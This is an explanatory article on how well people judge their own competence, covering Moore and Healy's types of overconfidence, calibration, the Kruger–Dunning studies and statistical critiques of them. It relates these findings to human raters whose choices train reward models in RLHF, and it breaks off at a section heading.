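# Whether people can judge their own competence, and what overconfidence means for training AI on human feedback

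## Basic ideas of self-assessment and human feedback

Self-assessment is a person's estimate of their own ability, or of how well they did on a task. Psychologists have compared these estimates with test results for decades and have often found a gap. This gap also matters for artificial intelligence, because developers train many AI systems partly on human judgments. People called raters read the answers that a language model (a program that produces text) gives to a question and mark the better one.

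A rater might have to choose between two answers to the question of whether two common medicines are safe together. One answer is yes, with a fluent account of how the liver breaks down both drugs, and the other is no, with a shorter reason. She knows enough about medicines to follow both answers but not enough to be sure which is right. It would help her to know how often she is right on questions like this, whether this is one of those she gets right, and whether another rater would do better. Psychologists measure these three judgments separately, and a person can be good at one and bad at another.

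### Three kinds of overconfidence

*The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) distinguishes three errors that researchers had treated as one, all called "overconfidence". Overestimation is thinking one's score is higher than it is. Overplacement is thinking one ranks higher among others than one does. Overprecision is being more certain of a belief than its accuracy warrants.

Suppose the rater judges two batches of twenty comparisons, one hard and one easy, and someone else knows the right choice in every pair. She scores exactly as well as the average rater on both batches.

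| | Hard batch | Easy batch |
|---|---|---|
| Her score | 10 | 18 |
| Her estimate of her score | 12 | 16 |
| Other raters' average score | 10 | 18 |
| Her estimate of their average | 13 | 15 |
| Overestimation | +2 | −2 |
| Overplacement | −1 | +1 |

The last row uses Moore and Healy's measure, which is the lead she believes she has over the others minus the lead she actually has. She overestimates her score and underestimates her rank on the hard batch, and does the reverse on the easy batch.

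Overprecision can vary independently of either. Suppose that after each batch she gives a range that she is 90 percent sure contains her score. If the range contains it only half the time, she is overprecise, even if her best guesses are right on average. She might even be too sure that she did badly. Moore and Healy report that when researchers ask people for 90 percent ranges around quantities such as the length of the Nile, the ranges contain the true value less than half the time.

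The numbers in the table come from a simplified version of Moore and Healy's own explanation. Before starting, the rater expects to get 14 out of 20. As she works, she forms an impression of how well she is doing, but she knows it is rough, so she moves her estimate only halfway from 14 towards it. She has even less information about the other raters, so her estimate of their score moves half as far as her estimate of her own. The exact fraction is arbitrary, since the theory only requires that people's estimates fall somewhere between what they expected and what they experienced. The explanation does not depend on vanity, and Moore and Healy do not claim that people consciously do this calculation. They admit that the theory does little to predict when overprecision will occur.

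They tested it on 82 students, who each took eighteen ten-question trivia quizzes and earned money both for scoring well and for predicting scores accurately. On the hard quizzes, the students averaged 0.71 correct answers but believed they had 1.50. On the easy ones, they averaged 8.86 and believed they had 8.64. Their estimates were right on average for quizzes of medium difficulty. Their beliefs about rank showed the opposite pattern, too low on hard quizzes and too high on easy ones. These errors are small, and a score of 0.71 leaves little room to underestimate, but the reversal is important because the claim that people are overconfident can't be checked until someone specifies the kind of overconfidence and the task.

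Raters usually judge one pair of answers at a time. If someone asks a rater how sure she is that she picked the better answer, overestimation and overprecision become the same thing, because being too sure means overrating both her performance and her knowledge. By Moore and Healy's count, about 74 percent of studies of overestimation measured confidence item by item. Asking raters to estimate how many they got right in a whole batch helps separate overestimation from overprecision.

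Developers may want to avoid hiring overconfident raters, but psychologists disagree about whether overconfidence is a stable trait. Li, Hale and Moore (2025), in *Is overconfidence an individual difference?*, found some stability within persons across subjects and over time, but little agreement between different measures of overprecision. They concluded that overconfidence varies more consistently with the situation. Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2026), in *Individual differences in overconfidence*, argue that a "core overconfidence" does persist, which they detect by analysing many measures together, though they accept that the single measures correlate only modestly. On either view, one short test would be a weak way to screen raters for overconfidence.

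### Calibration and metacognitive sensitivity

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, illustrate it with a weather forecaster whose predictions average a 60 percent chance of rain: if it rains on 60 percent of days, the forecaster is well calibrated. Metacognitive sensitivity is how well a person's confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones. (Metacognition is a person's monitoring of their own thinking.)

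Suppose two raters, Ruth and Karl, each judge 100 pairs and choose correctly in 60. Ruth always reports 60 percent confidence. She is perfectly calibrated, but her confidence can't help anyone find her mistakes because it never varies. Karl reports 90 percent confidence when he is right and 80 percent when he is wrong. Fleming and Lau use this pattern as a deliberately contrived example. Karl is badly calibrated, because his confidence averages 86 percent, far above his accuracy. But anyone who noticed the pattern could discard the choices he marked 80 percent and keep only correct ones.

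The Brier score, a popular overall measure of confidence, would hide this. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability for each answer and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower scores are better.

- Ruth: 0.6 × (0.6 − 1)² + 0.4 × (0.6 − 0)² = 0.240
- Karl: 0.6 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.4 × (0.8 − 0)² = 0.262

Ruth scores slightly better, although Karl's confidence is far more useful for cleaning up a dataset. The score combines calibration error and resolution, which Fleming and Lau show how to separate. Calibration error is 0 for Ruth and 0.262 for Karl. Resolution, the extent to which different confidence levels go with different rates of success, is 0 for Ruth and 0.24 for Karl. Higher resolution improves a person's score, but Karl's is not quite enough to offset the calibration error from his inflated confidence.

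A person's skill limits their sensitivity. Someone who guesses between two answers will be right half the time, and they cannot tell by introspection which guesses were lucky, because they made them all the same way. A rater is in that position when a question is entirely beyond her. Psychologists therefore also measure metacognitive efficiency, which is sensitivity relative to what a person's level of performance would allow.

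All of this requires a confidence report for every answer. Fleming and Lau point out that a single overall rating ("I think I did about eight out of ten") cannot separate the ingredients, because a person who rates themselves too highly may be reluctant to give a low number or may be unable to see their mistakes. The 1999 experiments behind the Dunning–Kruger effect, the pattern in which the lowest scorers on a test overestimate their performance most, relied on such overall ratings.

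### How a choice becomes a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is the procedure by which developers turn raters' choices into changes in a model. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces the standard recipe to OpenAI's InstructGPT model of 2022. It starts from a language model that developers have already taught to answer questions, where a raw model would only continue the text. In its common form it then runs as follows:

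1. The model produces two answers to the same prompt.
2. A rater picks the better one.
3. Developers collect many such choices and fit a reward model to them. This is a second model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number.
4. The language model produces fresh answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

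*The Alignment Ceiling* (Lambert and Calandra, 2023) lists variations on this method in which raters picked the best of a group of answers, ranked several or gave them scores, and some datasets include a label for ties. In the fourth step, developers usually add a penalty that keeps the language model from drifting too far from where it started. The reward model scores the new answers in this step, so the raters are no longer involved.

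To get from choices to numbers, developers generally use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the prompt, A and B are the two answers, and P is the probability that a rater picks A. The reward r(x, A) is the number that the reward model gives to answer A for that prompt, and r(x, B) is the same for B. The logistic function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. If the two rewards are equal, P is 50 percent. If A's reward is higher by 1, P is 73 percent, and if it is higher by 2, P is 88 percent.

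Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. For each pair, the training program computes a penalty of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). If the reward model scores the chosen answer 2 points above the rejected one, the penalty is about 0.13. If it scores the chosen answer 2 points below, the penalty is about 2.13 and the correction is larger. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical work on deep learning, describes this procedure as logistic regression on differences in reward.

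The formula's probabilities depend only on the differences between rewards. Adding 100 to every answer's reward leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a reward of 3 means nothing by itself. The reward also reflects whatever the raters were responding to when they chose, which may be truth, clarity or length. In *Targeting Misalignment*, Liu, Khajavi and colleagues (2025) warn that the method assumes the reward model reflects the supervision its developers intended, and that noisy, biased or limited human data often violate this assumption.

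The formula has no term for how sure the rater was. If the woman with the two medicines guesses and picks the fluent answer, her choice gets the same weight in the data as a pharmacist's.

### How much training still depends on human comparisons

In early 2023, just after the release of ChatGPT, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) drew much of the interest in post-training, the work developers do on a model after its initial training on text. But in the September 2026 edition of his book, Lambert calls RLHF just one piece of that work. He writes that most of the innovation has moved to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the result, such as a final answer in mathematics, and nobody has to compare responses. For prompts without a checkable answer, developers increasingly have an AI judge score each response against a rubric, a list of criteria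 often drafted by an AI model.

AI models now also do much of the comparing that people used to do. Lambert estimates that in 2026 one human preference costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while a judgment from an AI model costs less than a cent. He reports that human data are still used, and that companies often regard them as a major technical advantage. It is hard to establish how the work is divided between people and AI models, because companies publish little about it and, according to Lambert, no study has examined the balance across a broad range of tasks.

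Lambert cites research in which the best results came from sending the difficult cases to humans and the rest to AI judges. Liu and colleagues similarly propose asking people about answers on which the reward model and the original language model strongly disagree. In their experiments on two tasks, human feedback on a small number of these answers improved the result. If this becomes standard practice, raters will see fewer comparisons, but a larger share of them will be near the limit of what the raters know.

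Lambert also offers a rule of thumb that human preferences are noisy but have little bias, while AI preferences have little noise but more bias. Noise means errors that scatter in all directions, so averaging removes them. The rule sounds reasonable for matters of taste, but for factual questions it depends on raters' mistakes being scattered. If most people without medical training fall for the fluent answer about the liver, their error is systematic, meaning they err in the same direction, and hiring more of the same raters will not remove it.

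### Being right and knowing it

Whether raters are accurate is a separate question from whether they know how accurate they are, though the two are easily confused. *Metacognitive deficits in major depressive disorder*, a paper on self-monitoring in mental illness, describes people who do a task well without realising it and others who do it badly without realising it; both have poor metacognition. A person of modest ability can have good metacognition if they recognise how well the task is going and adjust their confidence to match.

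A developer should care both how accurate raters are and how well they recognize their own errors. Suppose one rater chooses correctly in 80 of 100 pairs but has no idea which 20 she got wrong. All her choices go into the data, so 20 percent of them are errors. A second rater chooses correctly in only 72 pairs but flags 50 of the 100 as too hard for him. He is right in 47 of the 50 he did not flag and in 25 of the 50 he flagged, which is no better than guessing. If the developer leaves out the flagged pairs, only 6 percent of the choices used are errors. The less accurate rater has supplied cleaner data, though only half as much, and the developer knows which pairs to send to an expert.

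Neither question applies to everything raters do. Much preference training concerns style, as Lambert stresses, and a rater who prefers a warmer style has not made a mistake. Accuracy becomes an issue when one answer is better regardless of what the rater thinks, as with the two medicines. To measure accuracy, a developer needs gold answers, meaning answers already known to be correct. To find out whether raters know how accurate they are, the developer also needs them to state their confidence in each choice. The basic comparison record contains only the prompt, the two answers and the rater's pick.

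## The 1999 experiments of Kruger and Dunning

Someone who writes ungrammatical sentences often can't see what is wrong with them, because recognizing a correct sentence takes the same knowledge as writing one. In *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, Kruger and Dunning (1999) used this observation to explain poor self-assessment. They argued that people who lack knowledge of a subject carry a dual burden: they make mistakes, and the same lack of knowledge keeps them from noticing. People generally choose the answer that seems best to them, so someone who notices nothing wrong will assume she did well. If the rater with the two medicines doesn't know how they interact, she may pick the wrong answer and have no way of knowing.

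This dual-burden account is an explanation of the Dunning–Kruger effect, and the effect could be real even if the explanation were false. Dunning separates the pattern from its cause in *The Dunning-Kruger effect and its discontents* (2022), as do two of his critics, McIntosh and Della Sala, in *Overconfident defenders of the Dunning-Kruger effect* (2022).

Earlier researchers had found that novices in physics, chess and tennis judge their own chances of success less accurately than experts do. But nobody had tested whether this weakness leads novices to overrate themselves. Kruger and Dunning made four predictions about "incompetent" people, by which they meant people less skilled than their peers at a particular task:

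1. They overestimate their performance far more than skilled people do.
2. They are worse at recognizing good work, whether their own or someone else's.
3. Seeing other people's work does not help them correct their view of themselves.
4. They can recognize their shortcomings if they become more skilled.

The participants were all Cornell undergraduates, and nearly all took part for course credit. After each test Kruger and Dunning divided them into quarters by score and compared their scores with their self-assessments. The students mostly rated themselves in percentiles. Someone at the 12th percentile has done better than about 12 percent of the group, so the average percentile in any group has to be about 50.

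### Jokes, logic and grammar

In the first study, 65 students rated 30 jokes on a scale from 1 to 11. Kruger and Dunning had asked professional comedians to rate the same jokes, and they ranked the students by how closely their ratings agreed with the comedians'. Students in the bottom quarter ranked at the 12th percentile on average but placed their own ability to recognize what is funny at the 58th.

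The comedians' ratings are a questionable standard. Eight comedians replied, and Kruger and Dunning dropped one whose ratings did not match the others'. A student with an unusual sense of humor would count as unskilled, just as a rater with unusual taste in prose might look like a bad rater. Kruger and Dunning acknowledged the problem, and their other studies used questions with definite answers.

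In the second study, 45 students answered twenty logic questions from a preparation guide for the law school admission test. On average, they guessed that they had 13.3 right, close to the actual 12.9, but placed their scores at the 61st percentile. In Moore and Healy's terms, the group overplaced itself without overestimating. The bottom quarter did both, guessing that they had 14.2 right when they had 9.6, and putting their scores at the 62nd percentile. The top quarter had 16.9 right but guessed 14.0, about the same as the bottom quarter's guess.

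In the third study, 84 students took a twenty-question grammar test. Each question showed a sentence with part underlined, and students either marked that part correct or chose one of four rewordings. These students had a better idea of their scores. The correlation between estimated and actual scores was .54, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, but the correlation between estimated and actual rank on the test was only .19. Students in the bottom quarter scored at the 10th percentile but guessed they were at the 61st.

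The table gives the main results of these studies and a fourth, which used logic problems about cards. The percentile estimates are of performance on the test, except in the humor study, where students rated their general ability. A dash marks a number that Kruger and Dunning either did not collect or reported only in a graph.

| | Humor | Logic | Grammar | Cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 65 | 45 | 84 | 140 |
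| **Bottom quarter** | | | | |
| Actual percentile | 12 | 12 | 10 | 13 |
| Estimated percentile | 58 | 62 | 61 | 53 |
| Questions right | – | 9.6 of 20 | 9.2 of 20 | 0.3 of 10 |
| Estimated questions right | – | 14.2 | 12.9 | 5.5 |
| **Top quarter** | | | | |
| Actual percentile | – | 86 | 89 | 90 |
| Estimated percentile | – | 68 | 70 | 79 |
| Questions right | – | 16.9 of 20 | 16.4 of 20 | 10 of 10 |
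| Estimated questions right | – | 14.0 | 16.9 | just under 9 |

The bottom quarters were small (16, 11, 17 and 37 students), and the weakest students at a selective university may be quite good at grammar by most standards. Still, the pattern appeared in all four studies. Kruger and Dunning recognized that regression to the mean would produce some of it, but they argued that regression alone would make the top and bottom quarters about equally wrong. Critics have since developed the regression objection.

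### Grading other people's answers

Four to six weeks after the grammar test, Kruger and Dunning invited the bottom and top quarters back, and all 36 students came. Each student received five classmates' completed tests and estimated how many of the twenty questions each classmate had answered correctly. The students knew that the five tests reflected the range of scores in the whole group, but they had no answer key.

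For each student, Kruger and Dunning calculated the correlation between the grades the student gave and the true scores. It averaged .37 in the bottom quarter and .66 in the top quarter. The five grades from each student were off by a total of 17.4 questions on average in the bottom quarter and 9.2 in the top, or about 3.5 and 1.8 questions per test. Both differences were statistically significant, though not by a wide margin. A correlation from only five tests is a rough measure of any one student's grading skill.

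Raters usually choose between two answers, so it helps to convert these correlations into choices. If grades and scores both follow a bell curve, the chance that a grader puts two randomly chosen tests in the right order is

½ + arcsin(r) / π

where r is the correlation and arcsin is in radians. This gives about 62 percent for the bottom quarter and 73 percent for the top, where guessing would give 50. The conversion is only approximate, but it suggests that the weaker graders were better than chance and that the stronger ones would still have chosen wrongly in about a quarter of pairs. Some of those pairs would have been nearly equal in quality.

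Kruger and Dunning did not record how the students graded. A natural method would be to compare each of the classmate's answers with one's own. Bottom-quarter students had averaged 9.2 right out of twenty, so one who graded this way would be using an answer key that was more than half wrong. A top-quarter student's key would have fewer than four errors. The weaker student would also give credit to classmates who shared her mistakes. If many graders held the same mistaken belief about grammar, their errors would be systematic.

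Of Kruger and Dunning's experiments, this one most resembles rating AI answers, but the two tasks differ in several ways. The students had taken the same test they graded, whereas a rater may never have tried to answer the question herself. The students saw only which options their classmates had chosen. A language model usually gives reasons, which may help a rater find an error or persuade her to overlook it. The students also graded whole tests of twenty questions, so they could be wrong about several questions and still rank the tests correctly, but a rater's choice often depends on a single point, such as whether two drugs interact.

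Kruger and Dunning treated grading as a test of metacognitive skill, because in their theory people use the same knowledge to judge their own work and other people's. But for a rater, judging other people's work is the task itself, so the correlations of .37 and .66 are evidence about how accurate raters of different skill might be. They don't show whether a weak rater knows which of her judgments to doubt, because Kruger and Dunning did not ask the students how sure they were of each grade.

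Kruger and Dunning asked the students to assess themselves again after grading other students' tests, and *The Dunning–Kruger Effect* (Dunning, 2011) gives the figures. The bottom quarter put their test performance at the 60.5th percentile before grading and the 65.4th afterwards, a change small enough to be chance. Seeing better work than their own did not lower their opinion of themselves. The top quarter raised their estimate from the 69.5th percentile to the 79.7th, closer to their true position at the 89th.

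Kruger and Dunning explain the top quarter's modesty by the false-consensus effect, the tendency to assume that others think and answer as you do. The best students had found the right answers and assumed that most of their classmates had too. On this explanation, they misjudged their classmates rather than themselves, and grading five ordinary tests corrected the mistake. In the grammar study, the top quarter estimated their scores almost exactly and were wrong only about their rank, which fits the explanation well. The logic study fits less well because the top quarter also underestimated their own scores by almost three questions, although with only 13 students that result was not quite statistically significant.

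### Teaching the rule

The fourth study tested whether students would recognize their mistakes after learning how to solve the problems. It used ten versions of the Wason selection task, a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1966. In one version, four cards show A, 7, B and 4. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the rule is that a card with a vowel must have an odd number. The student has to say which cards to turn over to test the rule.

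- **A** is a vowel, so an even number on the back would break the rule. This card needs turning.
- **7** is odd, so no letter on the back could break the rule.
- **B** is a consonant, and the rule does not cover consonants.
- **4** is even, so a vowel on the back would break the rule. This card needs turning.

The answer is A and 4. According to Dunning, people who consistently get these problems wrong usually turn over only the vowel (A), or the vowel and the number that fits the rule (A and 7).

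The 140 students took the test and assessed themselves. Then a randomly chosen half spent about ten minutes on a packet that taught them how to test rules of this kind, while the other half did an unrelated task. Afterwards everyone went back through their own test, marked each answer as right or wrong, and assessed themselves again. These are the results for the bottom quarter, who had solved an average of 0.3 problems out of ten:

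| | Trained, before | Trained, after | Untrained, before | Untrained, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated percentile for logical ability | 55 | 44 | 55 | no real change |
| Estimated percentile on the test | 51 | 32 | 55 | no real change |
| Estimated problems right | 5.3 | 1.0 | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| Answers marked accurately | – | 9.3 of 10 | – | 3.5 of 10 |

The trained students marked their own tests almost as accurately as the top quarter, who marked 9.9 of 10 answers correctly. They realized that they had solved about one problem, but they still placed their test performance at the 32nd percentile, when the bottom quarter was at the 13th. The packet covered logic and had no information about how their classmates had done.

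Kruger and Dunning assigned the packet at random, so the training very probably caused the change. The result also counts against the idea that the weakest students knew how badly they had done but did not want to admit it, since they admitted it readily after ten minutes of instruction.

Kruger and Dunning also argued that training worked by improving metacognitive skill, citing a statistical analysis of the bottom quarter. Once the analysis controlled for how accurately students marked their own tests, training no longer made a difference to their self-estimates. But for students who got almost everything wrong, marking accuracy and estimated score are nearly the same thing. A student who fails all ten problems and marks six of them as right has marked four accurately. The trained students could reach 9.3 accurate marks out of ten by marking nearly every answer as wrong. The overlap is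 smaller for the percentile estimates, but the analysis is still weaker evidence of a separate skill than it appears to be.

A more basic difficulty is that the training worked much like an answer key. It taught students a rule they could use to mark their own tests, but this does not prove that lacking the rule had made them overconfident. Suppose a student guesses that she got half the problems right only because she thinks she is fairly logical. Once she learns the rule, she will see that her answers were wrong and lower her estimate. The training would have the same effect whatever had caused her original confidence.

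Kruger and Dunning also didn't test students who were told that most people fail these problems but weren't taught the rule. If those students had also lowered their estimates, people would not need the skill itself to become more realistic. This matters for raters because a developer can't teach every rater pharmacology but could tell them that people without medical training often misjudge questions about drugs. Kruger and Dunning claim only that training is "one way" to make people recognize their incompetence. Later work, including Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths's *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect supports insensitivity to evidence*, has tested the dual-burden account more directly.

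A reanalysis of the same data suggests that the students' confidence came from a different source, the consistency of their approach. Dunning reports that 36 of the 140 students used the same approach on every problem. For 28 of them it was the right approach, and they solved all ten problems. The other eight used a wrong one and solved none. The 28 thought they had solved 8.9 problems on average, and the eight thought they had solved 8.3. Across all 140 students, confidence tracked consistency more closely than accuracy.

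Eight students are very few, but the result makes sense. Someone with a wrong method gets an answer every time and never feels lost, while someone who has no idea how to solve the problem may hesitate. A rater who believes that any two medicines sold without a prescription are safe together could judge a hundred questions about such combinations quickly and confidently. Her overconfidence would come more from this false belief than from a gap in her knowledge.

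### Where people notice that they lack a skill

Kruger and Dunning acknowledged that people sometimes recognize their own incompetence. They doubted, for example, that many of their readers would challenge Michael Jordan to a game of basketball. They also thought people overrate themselves for reasons other than the dual burden, including wishful thinking, selective memory and the habit of ignoring how good other people are. The bottom quarter overestimated their standing by about 50 percentile points on average. The other three quarters overestimated theirs by just over 6, which Kruger and Dunning admitted their account could not explain.

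Kruger and Dunning expected the problem mainly in subjects such as grammar and logic, where doing something right is mostly a matter of knowing what is right. In other activities, people can judge well but perform badly. A basketball coach may understand the game thoroughly but be unable to dunk, and a bad golfer can see where the ball lands. In Nautilus' interview *Why We Think We Know More Than We Do* (2026), Dunning likewise said that the effect is most worrying when performance and judgment overlap, as they do in logic but not in sports. Rating factual answers is closer to logic than to golf, since a rater who picks the wrong answer sees no sign of the mistake.

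To overestimate herself, a person also needs to know enough to think she can answer at all. Most people know they can't translate Slovenian proverbs or rebuild an eight-cylinder engine, and they tend, if anything, to rate themselves below their peers on such tasks. *Both better and worse than others depending on difficulty*, which repeats a separate study by Kruger, describes his explanation that people start from their own lack of skill and forget that most others lack it too.

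This could protect against overconfident ratings on very obscure questions, if raters recognized that the subject was beyond them and said so. But raters read answers that are already written, and Dunning argues that people claim expertise once they have enough fragments of information to put together a plausible response. A fluent explanation of how the liver breaks down two drugs supplies such fragments, and might make a rater feel able to judge a question she would never have tried to answer. None of the 1999 studies tested this, because the students judged jokes and answers to short questions, with no explanations attached.

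### The popular curve

Many people know the Dunning–Kruger effect from a graph that is not in the 1999 paper. It plots confidence against knowledge or experience. Confidence shoots up to a peak when someone has learned a little, falls, and then slowly rises again. Many versions label the peak "Mount Stupid", and the low point is the "Valley of Despair". In *Fake Graph* (2020), a university teacher who wanted to use the curve with students wondered how anyone had measured the quantities on its axes. Learning & the Brain's *Unbearable Irony* likewise concludes that Dunning and Kruger apparently did not draw it.

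The paper has a graph for each of its four studies. The horizontal axis divides the students into quarters, from the lowest scorers to the highest, and the lines show where each quarter ranked and where they thought they ranked. Kruger and Dunning did not follow anyone from beginner to expert, so their results can't show confidence rising and falling as a person learns. The least skilled students also placed themselves lower than the most skilled students did. On the logic, grammar and card tests, the bottom quarter put their performance at the 62nd, 61st and 53rd percentiles, while the top quarter put theirs at the 68th, 70th and 79th.

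## How much of the pattern statistics alone can produce

The weakest and strongest students could have given such similar estimates of their rank even if low skill did nothing to hide a person's mistakes, as long as everyone had the same weak sense of where they stood. A straight line is enough to show it:

estimated percentile = a + b × (actual percentile − 50)

Here a is the group's average guess, and b, the slope, is how far guesses rise for each point of actual rank. If people knew their ranks exactly, a would be 50 and b would be 1. In the logic study the average guess was 61. If the slope was 0.2, the bottom quarter, whose average percentile is 12.5, would guess 61 + 0.2 × (−37.5) = 53.5 on average. The top quarter, whose average percentile is 87.5, would guess 68.5. The bottom quarter would overestimate by 41 points and the top quarter would underestimate by 19, even though both quarters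 have equal insight into their ranks under this formula.

Subtracting the actual percentile from the guess shows where these errors come from:

error = (a − 50) − (1 − b) × (actual percentile − 50)

For the bottom quarter this is 11 + 30, and for the top quarter it is 11 − 30. The 30 points are regression to the mean. When two measures correlate imperfectly, people who are extreme on one are on average less extreme on the other. McIntosh and Della Sala give the example of height and weight. Very tall people are usually heavier than average, but as a group they are less exceptional in weight than in height. Similarly, people with very low scores will usually have less extreme opinions of their scores.

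The other 11 points are the better-than-average effect, the tendency of most people to rate themselves above the average person. *Why the unskilled are unaware* (Ehrlinger, Johnson and colleagues, 2008) cites a survey in which 42 percent of engineers at one company thought their work was in the top 5 percent, and another in which 94 percent of college professors called their work above average.

| Average guess | Bottom quarter | Top quarter |
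|---|---|---|
| Regression only (a = 50, b = 0.2) | 42.5 | 57.5 |
| Better-than-average effect only (a = 61, b = 1) | 23.5 | 98.5 |
| Both (a = 61, b = 0.2) | 53.5 | 68.5 |
| Students in the 1999 logic study | 62 | 68 |

The line accounts for about 41 of the 50 points by which the bottom quarter overrated itself. It gets the top quarter almost exactly right, though partly by luck, since 0.2 is only a convenient round number. But a straight line can't match the dip in the middle of the data. For the overall average to be 61, the guesses of the 21 students in the middle must have averaged about 56, which is lower than the bottom quarter's guess. That dip could be due to chance, because the bottom quarter had only eleven students. If individual guesses varied by 20 points or so, chance could easily move their average by 6.

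Krueger and Mueller (2002), in *Unskilled, unaware, or both?*, were the first to make this argument against the dual-burden account. When they statistically removed either regression or the better-than-average effect in their replication, the errors of high and low scorers became symmetric. The formula predicts this, since regression alone gives errors of +30 and −30, and the better-than-average effect alone gives everyone +11. They also looked for another variable that might mediate the link between low skill and poor self-assessment, and found none. High scorers did worse in one respect, because they were more likely to ignore their own estimates of other people's performance when judging their rank.

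On hard tasks, the average guess can fall below 50. With an average of 39 and the same slope, the top quarter would guess 41 points too low and the bottom quarter 19 points too high.

### What a shallow slope can hide

The slope equals the correlation between people's guesses and their actual scores, multiplied by the spread of the guesses and divided by the spread of the scores. A slope of 0.2 can therefore come from a weak correlation or from guesses that vary much less than the scores. This means the slope alone doesn't measure how little people know about themselves, and Magnus and Peresetsky (2022), in *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect*, warn against confusing it with the correlation.

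A hundred people might know their exact order, from worst to best, but be reluctant to give extreme answers. The worst guesses 51, the best guesses 71, and the others are evenly spaced in between. Their guesses correlate perfectly with their actual ranks, with a slope of 0.2. Another hundred people might have only a faint idea of their order, with guesses scattered across the scale but rising by 0.2 points on average for each point of rank. A chart of the average guess in each quarter would look the same for both groups, even though the first group's guesses could be used to rank its members perfectly and the second group's would be of little use.

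### Charts made from random numbers

Simulations with random numbers also produce the pattern. *The Dunning-Kruger Effect Explained*, an essay from Replication Index, quotes one that Ackerman, Beier and Bowen published in 2002. They generated 500 pairs of random numbers with a correlation of 0.19, called one number knowledge and the other self-reported knowledge, and divided the pairs into quarters by knowledge. On a scale with a mean of about 0 and a standard deviation of about 1, the bottom quarter averaged −1.22 for knowledge and −0.21 for self-report, while the top quarter averaged 1.36 and 0.27. By the usual reading, the bottom quarter overestimated its knowledge and the top quarter underestimated its knowledge.

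In Scientific American's *The Dunning-Kruger Effect Isn't What You Think It Is*, the mathematics professor Gaze describes giving 1,154 fictional people random test scores and random self-rankings, with no correlation between the two. The self-rankings average about the 50th percentile in every quarter of scorers. People in the bottom quarter actually average about the 12.5th percentile, so they appear to overestimate themselves by about 37.5 points.

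The chart therefore can't show that weak performers have less insight than strong ones, because it also appears when both have the same amount. But the simulation doesn't suggest that people know themselves well. The simulated people know nothing about their rank, so if real people produced the chart for the same reason, even the best performers would be unable to judge how they ranked.

Gaze does think people are fairly good at judging their own competence, but he bases this on a different study, which he did with the geologist Ed Nuhfer. After each question on a 25-question science test, students said whether they had "nailed it", were not sure or had no idea. In the bottom quarter, 16.5 percent significantly overestimated their ability and 3.9 percent significantly underestimated it, so nearly 80 percent were reasonably close. That figure depends on the cutoff for a significant error.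 Dunning objects that Nuhfer's group took detailed self-assessments and sorted people into crude categories, such as more or less than 20 points overconfident. With that cutoff, a student could overestimate by four questions out of 25 and still count as accurate.

A later study, *Unskilled but Aware of It* (Nuhfer and Fleisher, 2026), compared 11,229 scores on a science literacy test with the overall ratings participants gave themselves afterwards. Nuhfer and Fleisher concluded that at least 90 percent of participants took the exercise seriously and judged themselves reasonably well, with modest errors in both directions. They also simulated people who answered everything at random, and found that they could account for nearly all the gross overestimates. Someone who clicks through a test without reading it will get a very low score, and an equally careless self-rating will usually be higher.

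The fit between the numbers does not prove that the overestimators were guessing, and guessing is more likely on a low-stakes test like this one. Still, a developer who sees raters with poor accuracy and high confidence should consider whether they read the answers at all. A rater who clicks at random needs a different remedy from one who has studied both answers about the medicines and believes the wrong one.

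### Luck in the test score

A test score also depends partly on luck. Some students score in the bottom quarter because they had a bad day or got unfamiliar questions, and their own estimate of their ability may be more accurate than the score. Krueger and Mueller argued that this measurement error makes the worst performers look less able than they are, and much of the overestimation in their data disappeared when they corrected for it.

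Ehrlinger and colleagues, including both Dunning and Kruger, tested how much of the pattern comes from unreliable test scores. They asked 124 psychology students to estimate their results as they finished a real exam. The class took another exam five weeks later, and students' ranks on the two correlated at .52, which was used as an estimate of the test's reliability. The standard correction divides the slope relating estimated rank to actual rank by this reliability. It reduced the bottom quarter's overestimate of about 49 percentile points by only about 5.

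The correction does so little because the original slope was so shallow. The averages for the top and bottom quarters imply a slope of about 0.17. Dividing this by 0.52 gives about 0.32, still far from 1. In raw scores, the correction reduced the bottom quarter's overestimate from 8.4 points out of 40 to 7.2, and the top quarter's underestimate from 1.7 points to 0.2.

The same group asked debaters at a college tournament to estimate how judges had scored them, before anyone had seen the results. These scores were more reliable, at .85. The correction reduced the bottom quarter's overestimate only from 2.0 points to 1.9, on a scale where nearly all scores fell between 22 and 27. The weakest debaters thought they had won 59 percent of their matches but had actually won 22 percent.

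Luck in the score is therefore a small part of the explanation, at least in these two settings. But Replication Index points out that regression does not depend on luck. A student's score of 60 percent is exactly the share of questions she got right, and if her guess about that number is imperfect, regression will appear however reliable the test is. McIntosh and Della Sala make the same reply to Dunning, and note that the regression between height and weight remains however precisely both are measured.

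*The persistent irony of the Dunning-Kruger Effect*, in The Psychologist, also objects to "double dipping", in which researchers use the same score both to sort people into groups and to measure how wrong they were. It says researchers usually do this. A student who scores low through bad luck goes into the bottom group and looks overconfident for the same reason. Dunning answers with a study by Feld, Sauermann and de Grip, who sorted economics students by their grades in earlier courses and then compared the students' estimates of their scores on a new exam with their actual scores. The pattern was somewhat weaker but still there.

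Dunning gave another answer in 2011, which Replication Index quotes and finds unsatisfactory. He wrote that calling the pattern "regression" only relabels it, because one still has to explain why people's opinions of their performance have so little to do with their actual performance. He is right that regression does not explain why the slope is 0.2 rather than 0.8. But the dual-burden account is about a difference between people, and a shallow slope shared by everyone is not evidence of such a difference.

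### The floor and ceiling of the scale

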